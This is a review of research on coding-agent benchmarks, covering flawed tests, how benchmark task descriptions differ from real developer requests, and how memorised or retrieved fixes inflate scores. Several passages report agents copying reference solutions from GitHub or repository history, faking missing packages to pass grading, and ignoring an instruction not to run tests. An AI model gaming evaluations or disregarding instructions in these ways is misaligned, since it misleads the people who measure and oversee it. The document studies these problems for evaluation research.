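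Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, including 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (16%) were wrong. They also found that the evaluation harness sometimes misread test names in the log, for example by mistaking a test's description for its name. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Across the two benchmarks they studied, the new tests and the correction together exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed.

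The effect on the top scores was small. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent that had been second. But UTBoost probably missed many weak tests, because it can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it depends on the model writing the right test.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) found more errors with a more aggressive method. It adds tests for code that the original tests never reach, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the added tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 20%. The patches came from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, and the rejections would lower those submissions' average score from about 74% to 59%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had errors in their logic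 and 35 were incomplete fixes.

But stronger tests can also reject good work. SWE-ABS reports that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. Those tests were revised or removed before the main evaluation. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The gold patch limited the displayed text to 42 characters, and the added tests treated details like this as requirements, even though the issue doesn't mention a limit.

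The estimates of 8%, 11% and 20% come from different agents and methods, so they don't show whether newer agents make more of these mistakes. They do suggest that a team should expect some passing patches to be wrong, perhaps one in ten or more. (Maintainers may also reject correct patches for other reasons, such as poor style.)

### Tests that reject correct patches

Other tests are too strict. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. One issue was a request for these diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. That name isn't in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start. SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove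 tasks like this, but this one passed both the filters and a review by three people.

Tests can also check work that the issue doesn't mention. In another SymPy task, the issue reports that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, sometimes misses zero as a solution. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, and its tests check all three. An agent that correctly fixes only the reported problem can therefore fail.

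OpenAI found both of these tasks in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
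|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose the tasks that were hardest for its model, which are probably flawed more often than the rest. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

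That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. Of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, they inspected 40 and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. They reached 10% by assuming that tasks solved by only one or two of the submissions were also invalid at that rate.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many of the hard tasks are flawed. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were invalid, that would be 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of Brand and Denain's range. Chance in a sample of 40 is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and OpenAI's rate of 59%. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, who may have noticed more problems, and the two groups may also have used different standards for calling a task invalid. Brand and Denain describe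 their judgments as deliberately strict, so leniency on their part probably doesn't explain the gap.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own environment, where they could read the code and run the tests. This helped them distinguish missing requirements from those a programmer could infer from nearby code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken,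 or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

The main problems were overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that barely check the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on the last problem. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents and researcher who did the other review named it in 4.1%.

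Other work also suggests that many of SWE-bench Pro's tests are too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, changed 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. In 75 of the 102, the tests were too narrow.

SWE-bench Pro's tests also compare poorly with those of other benchmarks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model score the grading tests of three benchmarks from 0 to 100 and kept tasks whose tests scored at least 80. It kept 93% of SWE-bench Multilingual's tasks and 97% of DeepSWE's, which people wrote by hand, but only 63% of SWE-bench Pro's. A task below 80 isn't necessarily broken, but the same procedure rejected a much larger share of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, so the problem seems worse there than in benchmarks built from public code generally.

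### How can a model pass a broken task?

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be 73% by the lower count of broken tasks and 66% by the higher one. The model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks and failed 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count, or at least 105 of the 249 in the higher one.

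OpenAI doesn't report how often models passed the broken tasks, so we have to infer the explanation. Weak tests probably explain part of it, since they make a task easier. They affect 4.1% of tasks (about 30) by the lower count and 9.4% (about 69) by the higher one. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the lower count, or 36 by the higher one.

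The model may have passed some of these tasks despite their strict tests by choosing the same approach as the original developer. For instance, it could have guessed a function's name from the names of similar functions nearby. It may also have remembered the original solution from its training data, although OpenAI found less evidence of this than for SWE-bench Verified.

The same reasoning applies to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of its 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. But passing a flawed task may depend on guessing or remembering a detail that the task leaves out, which an agent couldn't do in private code. In a company, the agent could ask for the detail, or a colleague could change the test.

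Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are, and weak tests make them look better. These errors could partly cancel out in the average score, but not for each agent. Strict tests would favor an agent that is good at guessing developers' choices, and an agent that works carefully would gain nothing from weak tests.

### What does an agent lose when code has few tests?

Poorly tested production code gives an agent fewer warnings when it breaks something and fewer examples of how the code should behave. Suppose a company's invoicing code has no tests, and an agent changes how it rounds discounts to resolve one customer's complaint. If the tax report relies on the old rounding, a test could reveal the problem in seconds, but without one the company might not find out until it files its taxes.

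The closest experiment, *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from running tests. It gave agents 200 SWE-bench tasks, once with freedom to run code and once with instructions not to run tests or project scripts and with the project's dependencies left uninstalled. Across Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the average resolve rate was 69.75% when agents could run code freely and 68.5% when they were restricted. The 1.25-point difference could easily be chance. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens in the restricted runs.

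Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so Lin and colleagues also blocked the test commands directly on 100 tasks. It resolved 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run tests. This difference isn't statistically significant either, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

Testing may have mattered little because the bugs were easy to fix by reading. The two agents finished 54% to 66% of their attempts with a single edit. The agents may also have known some of the solutions from training. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an older model, trained before SWE-bench Verified came out, which also did about as well without tests. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the fixes were public before the benchmark was and the model solved only about 10% of the tasks.

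The experiment also doesn't reproduce a poorly tested codebase. The agents could still read the existing tests, and they worked on mature projects whose developers had used those tests for years. An agent working in untested code would have no tests to read as examples and no test failures to warn it of mistakes.

The tests that agents choose for themselves often miss their mistakes. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without testing. Among those where the agent had tested its patch, Claude Code had at least one passing test run in 81% of cases and Codex in all of them. Agents' own tests also often missed their mistakes in BOBA-Bench.

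Asking another agent to review the work doesn't solve this. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code, half of it wrong, and let them write and run their own tests. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Agents make better use of tests that come from someone else. When Cuadron and Gupta told two models only that their work had failed, the models repaired 30% of the failures in the first round and 54% to 59% after eight rounds. One message naming the failing tests helped as much as about three rounds of the vaguer message. Agents also gained 4 to 5 points from seeing the tests for earlier requests, partly because those tests exposed broken features and partly because they revealed names and conventions.

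Seeing the tests can help an agent much more when the tests describe most of the work. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents write a whole project from a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 40.2% of the tests when they were hidden and 59.4% when it could see them, and the number of projects it completed rose from 3 to 18. These gains overstate how much ordinary tests would help, because the agent saw the exact tests used to grade it.

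None of these experiments gradually removes tests from a large existing codebase, so we still don't know how much harm poor coverage does there. The results so far suggest that the harm is small for short, well-described bugs and larger when an agent has to preserve behaviour that the request doesn't mention. A team can reduce that risk by having someone who knows the code write tests for its current behaviour before an agent changes it. In the invoicing example, one test of the tax report's totals might be enough.

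## How do benchmark task descriptions differ from what developers ask for?

An agent can only add or preserve the right behaviour if it knows what somebody wants. In SWE-bench it learns this from a public issue, which averages 195 words. Some newer benchmarks use a brief that experts have rewritten. At work, the agent gets whatever a developer types into a coding assistant. The three can look very different:

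- A public issue. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, reproduce one from Django titled "Migrate signals verbose stdout emissions are not capturable". It includes the command that causes the problem, the two functions involved and a link to an earlier discussion. Other issues are much thinner. One from SymPy asks for plain-text printing of a mathematical function and gives no other details.
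- An expert's brief. For one task in SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had only a developer's note to start from: "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". (A vCard is a file that holds someone's contact details.) The rewritten brief explains how the import fails, whom this affects and how to reproduce it. It also lists which fields the program must read and tells the agent to ignore unknown ones.
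- A typed request. Jha and colleagues quote a developer at Meta who wrote that "the power search filter is not working properly". The developer then pointed the assistant to a file and asked it to make the filter work the same way.

### Are real requests shorter?

Real requests are shorter on average, but the difference in length is smaller than these examples suggest. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the first message of each session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that asked for a software change. These averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for the task descriptions in four benchmarks. A few prompts with long pasted error logs may have raised the average, so the typical request could be much shorter.

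The larger difference is in what the requests contain. Kim and colleagues had a language model sort the contents of each bug report into five categories: the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce it, details of the user's system, and anything else. For new features they used three: the request itself, the reason for it, and anything else. About 88% of the real prompts contained only the problem or request, sometimes with a little extra information such as a link, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The tone also differed, with 87% of the real prompts casual and 94% of the benchmark descriptions formal.

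These categories come from GitHub's issue templates, so they suit issues better than prompts. There is no separate category for instructions like "copy how this other file does it", which can be very useful to an agent. The 88% figure therefore shows that most prompts lack the parts of a good bug report, but some of those prompts may still contain enough information for an agent to do the work.

Other evidence on prompt length is mixed. In the single project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, over 80% of 2,801 prompts had 100 words or fewer. But the agent already had extensive notes on the project, and there were about ten prompts per session, so many were presumably short follow-ups. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) quotes developers who write long prompts with file names, function names, error messages and even an architecture plan. These developers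 had found that detailed plans worked well, so their quotes don't show how common long prompts are.

### Requirements and interface names in SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements and an interface to the problem statements in SWE-bench Pro. Experts wrote the requirements by looking at the tests and the gold patch. If a test checks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement gives the wording. The interface lists the names, inputs, outputs and locations of any new functions or classes that the tests use. In the Open Library task, the interface specifies a new function called `stage_from_google_books` in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`.

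The benchmark's builders added details to the task descriptions because hidden tests can otherwise reject a working solution over a name or message that a solver could not have guessed. Developers' notes were often incomplete or missing, and the original discussions sometimes relied on screenshots and links.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved about two-thirds fewer of the public tasks when given the problem statement alone, without the added requirements and interfaces. GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

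It would be a mistake to blame the whole drop on agents misunderstanding vague requests. Deng and colleagues attribute it to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. Some of the lost successes may also be real mistakes, since the requirements describe behaviour as well as names. The experiment doesn't separate the two. (Even with these additions, OpenAI's audit found tasks in SWE-bench Pro that omit requirements their tests enforce.)

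The additions also include design decisions that a developer at a company might expect the agent to make. An interface with a file path, for example, specifies where to put the new code and how to divide it into functions. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, recommend checking whether a benchmark's hints match what a team normally provides. A benchmark that supplies an interface is realistic for a team whose engineers design one before handing over the work, but it leaves the design work untested for a team that describes only what the user should see.

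Hints may also affect how much code agents write. Shayanfar and colleagues looked at the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved in five benchmarks. Its patches were usually larger than the gold patches on FeatBench, which gives no hints, and about the same size on FEA-Bench, which provides function signatures and descriptions. But these benchmarks also contain different kinds of changes, so hints may not be the reason.

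### Real requests at Meta

Harvest, the benchmark that Jha and colleagues built by undoing merged changes in Meta's current code, gives the agent a developer's request exactly as typed. To connect requests with changes, they used the coding assistant's own logs, which record when a developer accepts its code and keeps it in the merged version. They then applied several filters before running any tests:

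- They dropped any change that came out of more than one conversation, because no single request described it. For this version of the benchmark, they also kept only conversations with a single prompt.
- They dropped requests that mentioned the merged change by its number, since the agent could look it up with Meta's internal tools and copy the answer.
- They dropped automatic messages, such as a standard request to summarise a conversation.
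- They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the remaining requests into 17 types and dropped those that tests can't easily check, such as requests to explain code, write documentation or adjust how a screen looks.
- They had an agent read the candidate tests and drop any that didn't depend on the changed code.

The 132 tasks in Harvest represent well under 1% of the tens of thousands of changes it started from. The sorting step was about as reliable as a person. On a sample of 100 requests, it matched the judgment of two researchers 87 times, while the researchers had initially agreed with each other 85 times. Most of its errors were requests it dropped unnecessarily. For instance, it misclassified "Can you add some logs" as a request to investigate something rather than to change code.

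Harvest's mix of tasks is very different from SWE-bench's. An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classifies 87% of SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. In Harvest, refactoring and feature requests are the most common types, more common than bug fixes, and no type makes up more than a quarter of the tasks. Hack is the most common language, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin.

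The median change has 39 lines in two files. The average is 698 lines, but this is almost entirely due to one change of 77,879 lines. The other 131 average about 109 lines, close to the average in SWE-bench Pro.

Jha and colleagues read all 132 requests and found four habits that are rare in public issues. Developers used internal names and abbreviations without explaining them. They described something that an earlier change had broken and asked the agent to find the cause. They asked the agent to copy an existing pattern. In one such request, a developer asked it to find every place that uses a certain type and add a new type in the same way, with two existing types as examples. Developers also asked for steps beyond the code, such as following a saved plan or assigning reviewers. Most requests showed at least one of these habits.

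Five models attempted each task three times, and their average resolve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, too close to rank the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Newer models would probably do better.

These scores are far below those on SWE-bench Verified, but the style of the requests may not be the main reason. Harvest also differs in its languages, tools, codebase size and mix of tasks. Each of its requests had already led an assistant to write code that a developer merged, so few can have been too vague to act on. Some failures may occur because the tests fit the merged version and reject other reasonable readings of the request. In other cases, the developer may have improved the assistant's code before merging it.

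Harvest's requests are probably clearer than the average request from Meta's developers. The filters removed ambiguous requests and any conversation that never led to a merged change. Limiting the benchmark to single prompts also removes the exchanges in which developers correct an agent or add what they forgot to mention. Such exchanges are common in *SWE-chat*, where users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in 4.5%. All of Harvest's requests went to one assistant, and people may write differently to another, depending on what they have learned it can do.

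### The same task in different words

To measure how much the description matters, Kim and colleagues changed the descriptions of 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and left the code, tests and gold patch the same. They divided each description into the categories above, kept only the problem or request and sometimes the "anything else" part, and had a language model rewrite what remained in a casual style. The table shows the resolve rates of seven models and how far those rates fell for each type of task.

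| Model | Original description | Realistic description | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 points | −5.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 points | −4.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 points | −4.2 points |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 points | −2.5 points |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 points | −6.0 points |
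| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 points | −0.5 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 points | −2.8 points |
| Average | 46.8% | 40.4% | −9.1 points | −3.7 points |

The success rate drops by 6.4 points on average, or about one success in seven. This drop is real but modest given how much information the new descriptions leave out. It may be smaller for an ordinary issue, because the experiment included only descriptions that contained every category of information, so more could be removed from them than from most. None of the seven models tested is among today's strongest, which may be better or worse at inferring the missing information.

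Kim and colleagues also added and removed categories separately. Including the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by about 8 points, nearly as much as the whole drop for bug fixes in the table. Including the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. Steps to reproduce a bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. Changing only the style had small effects that varied between models, so a developer probably loses little by writing casually. (An earlier experiment, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into realistic requests, but it changed several properties at once and so couldn't show which ones mattered.)

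### What happens when agents can ask questions?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from asking questions about vague requests, as a developer can. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified until an agent shouldn't be able to solve them from the text alone. They then tested each agent with the full issue, with the short version alone, and with the short version plus a simulated user it could question. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full issue, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. When these didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't know.

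Asking questions helped all six models, raising their resolve rates by up to 74% relative to the short version alone. A gain of that size would take a model from solving 20% of the tasks to about 35%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolve rate on full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

These gains are probably larger than a team would see, because the summaries were extremely vague. The median summary kept only 3% of the names and other specific terms in the original issue, while vague issues in real projects tend to include more code snippets and error messages. The simulated user was also always available and willing to answer.

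The agents rarely asked questions unless the instructions pushed them to. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full and shortened issues and told them to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues. When the instructions stressed that success depended on asking, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

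A scaffold can also encourage agents to ask questions. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes one that separates noticing missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it resolved 69.4% of the tasks in a vague version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Agents therefore seem able to recover much of the performance they lose to vague requests, if someone answers their questions.

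### Is a suggested fix a leaked solution?

Some issues contain too much information. In the Django username task, Grosse's report included the stricter end marker that solves the problem, so the agent can read the key part of the answer before opening the code. Brand and Denain report that Aleithan and colleagues call this a "solution leak" and take it as a sign that SWE-bench is unrealistic and too easy.

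Brand and Denain disagree. They point out that people who report bugs in public projects often suggest a fix, and that many projects' issue templates ask for one. Deleting these suggestions would make a benchmark's task descriptions less like the reports maintainers receive. The suggestions also aren't always right. In one SymPy task, the merged fix differed slightly from the one in the issue. Another issue suggests a type of warning that the developers didn't use, so an agent that followed the suggestion could fail the tests.

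Suggested fixes are a normal part of public bug reports, but a realistic public issue can still be a poor model of a request inside a company. A customer-support employee who reports a bug probably won't include a line of code that fixes it, while an engineer who has already found the cause may well type the solution into the prompt. A team that mostly receives reports without suggested fixes should therefore expect a lower success rate than the one measured on the benchmark. Researchers could estimate the difference by scoring issues with and without a suggested fix separately, or better, by deleting the suggestion from the same issues and running the agent again.

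### What can the agent find out for itself?

Missing information matters much less if the agent can recover it from the code. Suppose a developer writes, "Discounts on invoices are rounding wrong, please fix." An agent can find the function that calculates discounts, run it to see the error and check how nearby code handles money. But it may not be able to tell whether the company wants to round each item or only the total. Both are reasonable and the code does neither correctly, so someone in the finance department has to decide.

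This distinction helps explain the results of the rewording experiment. Steps to reproduce a bug made no measurable difference, probably because an agent can often reproduce the bug without them and the prepared environment makes details of the user's system less important. Describing the desired behaviour made a large difference because the code shows only what the program does now.

File locations are another example of information that an agent can recover. In the experiment with the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of tasks when it had asked which files to change and 38% when it hadn't. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was only about 6 points, although the paper gives inconsistent resolve rates for that model. The agents chose when to ask, so the tasks in the two groups may differ. Still, a location is plausibly worth less to an agent that searches well. Both Sonnet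 models usually explored the code first and then asked about behaviour, such as which input fails. A user is more likely to know that than which files to change.

Some information, such as the meaning of an internal abbreviation or the reason for an earlier change, is written down outside the code. Meta's developers write notes for agents about coding conventions, build tools and common patterns. When Jha and colleagues gave these notes to a simple scaffold, the resolve rate on Harvest rose by 6.4 points, but runs took 32% longer. The notes did not help a scaffold with about three times as many tools, including better code navigation and internal knowledge search. So good tools can replace some of what a request leaves out.

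Models can also fill in missing details from general knowledge. One shortened issue concerned how to interpret two-digit years, and Qwen 3 Coder correctly guessed the intended rule from public internet standards. It couldn't do that for a rule that only one company uses, so public benchmarks may make vague requests look less harmful than they are in private code. For such rules, adding a sentence about the intended result to the request is probably the easiest remedy, but only about 5% of the real prompts that Kim and colleagues studied included the desired behaviour or the reason for a feature.

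## How much does it help that models have seen the code before?

Public code can give an agent three advantages that it wouldn't have in a private codebase:

- Project knowledge. A model that has read Django's code during training knows roughly where things are and what they are called. In the username task, it could go straight to `validators.py`.
- A remembered fix. The model may have read the pull request that solves the task, or just a later version of the code that includes the fix. Researchers call the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in training data contamination.
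- A retrieved fix. The agent finds the solution during the test, either in the repository's recorded history or online.

Knowing the project is a fairly realistic advantage for a model, since a developer who has worked on a codebase for a year knows it too. But a developer fixing a new bug at work can't remember the fix or look it up.

### Can models recite the answers?

OpenAI cited a probe of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as part of its evidence when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the model being probed to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each one. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too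 much away.

For the username task, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash little more than the ID and asked for the description and patch. Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct change to both lines of `validators.py`, with the right line numbers. For another Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that the developers had added to the login code. (It put them slightly too early in the function, where they would reject some valid logins, so a remembered fix doesn't always work as recalled.)

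The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece and checked whether it added correct details it hadn't been given. Every model did this for more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure probably includes some good guesses, because naming the affected file was enough to count.

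Remembering a detail can let a model pass a task it would otherwise fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests use a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. If memory explained all 31 passes, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it explains. Memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

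### Do models know the project or the fix?

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to name the file that needed fixing. The models were given only the issue and the project's name, without any code. The table averages the results in the paper's chart.

| Source of the issues | Average of ten models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% |
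| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50% | 59% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 56% |

(The paper's text gives 53% as the upper limit for the other projects, but two models in the chart are above that.)

The models named the right file half the time even for the newer issues, so much of their success probably comes from project knowledge and clues in the issues. Remembered tasks could explain the extra 17 points on SWE-bench Verified. Clearer issues could too, but the gap was still about 20 points after Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mention a file path or an import. The models did no better on newer issues from the 12 SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects, so the data give little support to Liang and colleagues' conclusion that models are biased towards those 12.

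In another test, eight models were given the code just before each fix and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. Some of these matches could be luck, since about a third of the fixes change only one or two lines. And an agent that can search the code may gain little from remembering a file's name, so neither test shows how much memorization raises resolve rates.

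### What happens when researchers disguise the code?

Chen and colleagues measured how having seen the code before affects resolve rates by giving agents the same SWE-bench Verified tasks in original and disguised versions. To disguise a task, they reworded the issue and replaced the project's names throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the functions in the affected files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it does. Software translated the agent's work back into the original names so that the usual tests could grade it.

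| Model | Original | Disguised | Change | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 points | 46 → 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 points | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points | 11 → 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 points | 51 → 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its drop in score probably overstates the effect across the full benchmark.

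For the other three models, Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the code around the bug lowered them by only 1.2 to 2.8. Rewriting should have had a larger effect if agents were mostly pasting in remembered patches, so knowledge of the project seems to matter more than remembered fixes. However, new names may also stop a model from recognising a task it has seen.

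The disguise may also lower scores by making the code harder for anyone to read. `LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That is some evidence that familiarity explains the drop on the older tasks. But if the disguise had cut successes by a quarter, as it did for this model on SWE-bench Verified, the difference would be only about five tasks, which chance could hide. The true effect of familiarity may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

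Familiarity with the code may reduce agents' effort more than it reduces their failures. Agents used 2.4 to 3.6 times as many input tokens on the disguised code, and in the two models analysed, over 80% of the extra steps went to exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

### Memorised code in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta looked for a link between memory and success in BOBA-Bench's 20-request chains. They gave each model the first 40% of a changed block of code and asked for the rest. Three Claude models reproduced 14% to 19% of the blocks almost word for word, while the GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced less than 2%. Cuadron and Gupta then compared how often each Claude model completed chains in the projects it had memorised and in the others:

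| Model | Blocks reproduced | Difference in memorised projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | −4.6 points | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | −7.2 points | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | +8.9 points | −4.6 to +21.9 |

None of the models did measurably better on the projects it had memorised. But the intervals are wide enough to include gains as large as most of the drops in the disguise experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other. The memorised projects could also have been harder than the rest.

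The models also seem to make little use of the code they have memorized. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly, but its solutions to the corresponding requests contained only 20% of the same lines on average. One reason may be that a memorized fix often doesn't fit in BOBA-Bench, because the agent is building on its own earlier code instead of the developers'.

### Fixes that agents find during the test

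Like SWE-bench Multilingual, the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro left later fixes in the history of some repositories, and agents copied some SWE-bench Pro solutions from that history. Agents can also find fixes online. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. Copying had therefore raised its score by about 16 percentage points (114 of the 731 public tasks). The disguise lowered no model's score by that much. Copying may also explain how some models passed SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests were broken.

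Agents don't always look for the answer online. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs. On SWE Atlas, Scale Labs found that agents searched for files on GitHub in only 4 of 210 trials, and all four of those trials failed.

Stopping an agent from looking up a fix is easier than stopping it from remembering one. Dan and colleagues removed the repositories' later history and blocked every network connection except the one to the model. They also graded each patch in a clean container, because some agents had faked missing packages outside their patch. With these precautions, Claude Opus 5 still resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. The best agents therefore don't need to look up the fixes, but they may still remember some of them.

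### Do newer, copyleft or private tasks solve the problem?

A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when it was trained, but new tasks soon predate the training of newer models. Only one of BOBA-Bench's 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff that Cuadron and Gupta checked. New tasks can also be harder, so a low score on them doesn't prove contamination. GPT-5.4-mini scored 30 points lower on the 110 newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but the disguise lowered its SWE-bench Verified score by only 11 points, so most of the gap probably comes from something other than familiarity.

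Researchers can also put new bugs into familiar code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained models to do this and used the same files as the SWE-bench Verified tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 92% of the original tasks but only 33% to 48% of the new ones. This looks like strong evidence of remembered fixes, until one compares it with a simpler way of creating bugs in the same files. The model resolved 75% to 80% of those, although their fixes were just as new. Difficulty clearly explains much of the drop. (Scores in this paper also aren't comparable with those in the disguise experiment. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified here and 46.8% there, with the same scaffold.)

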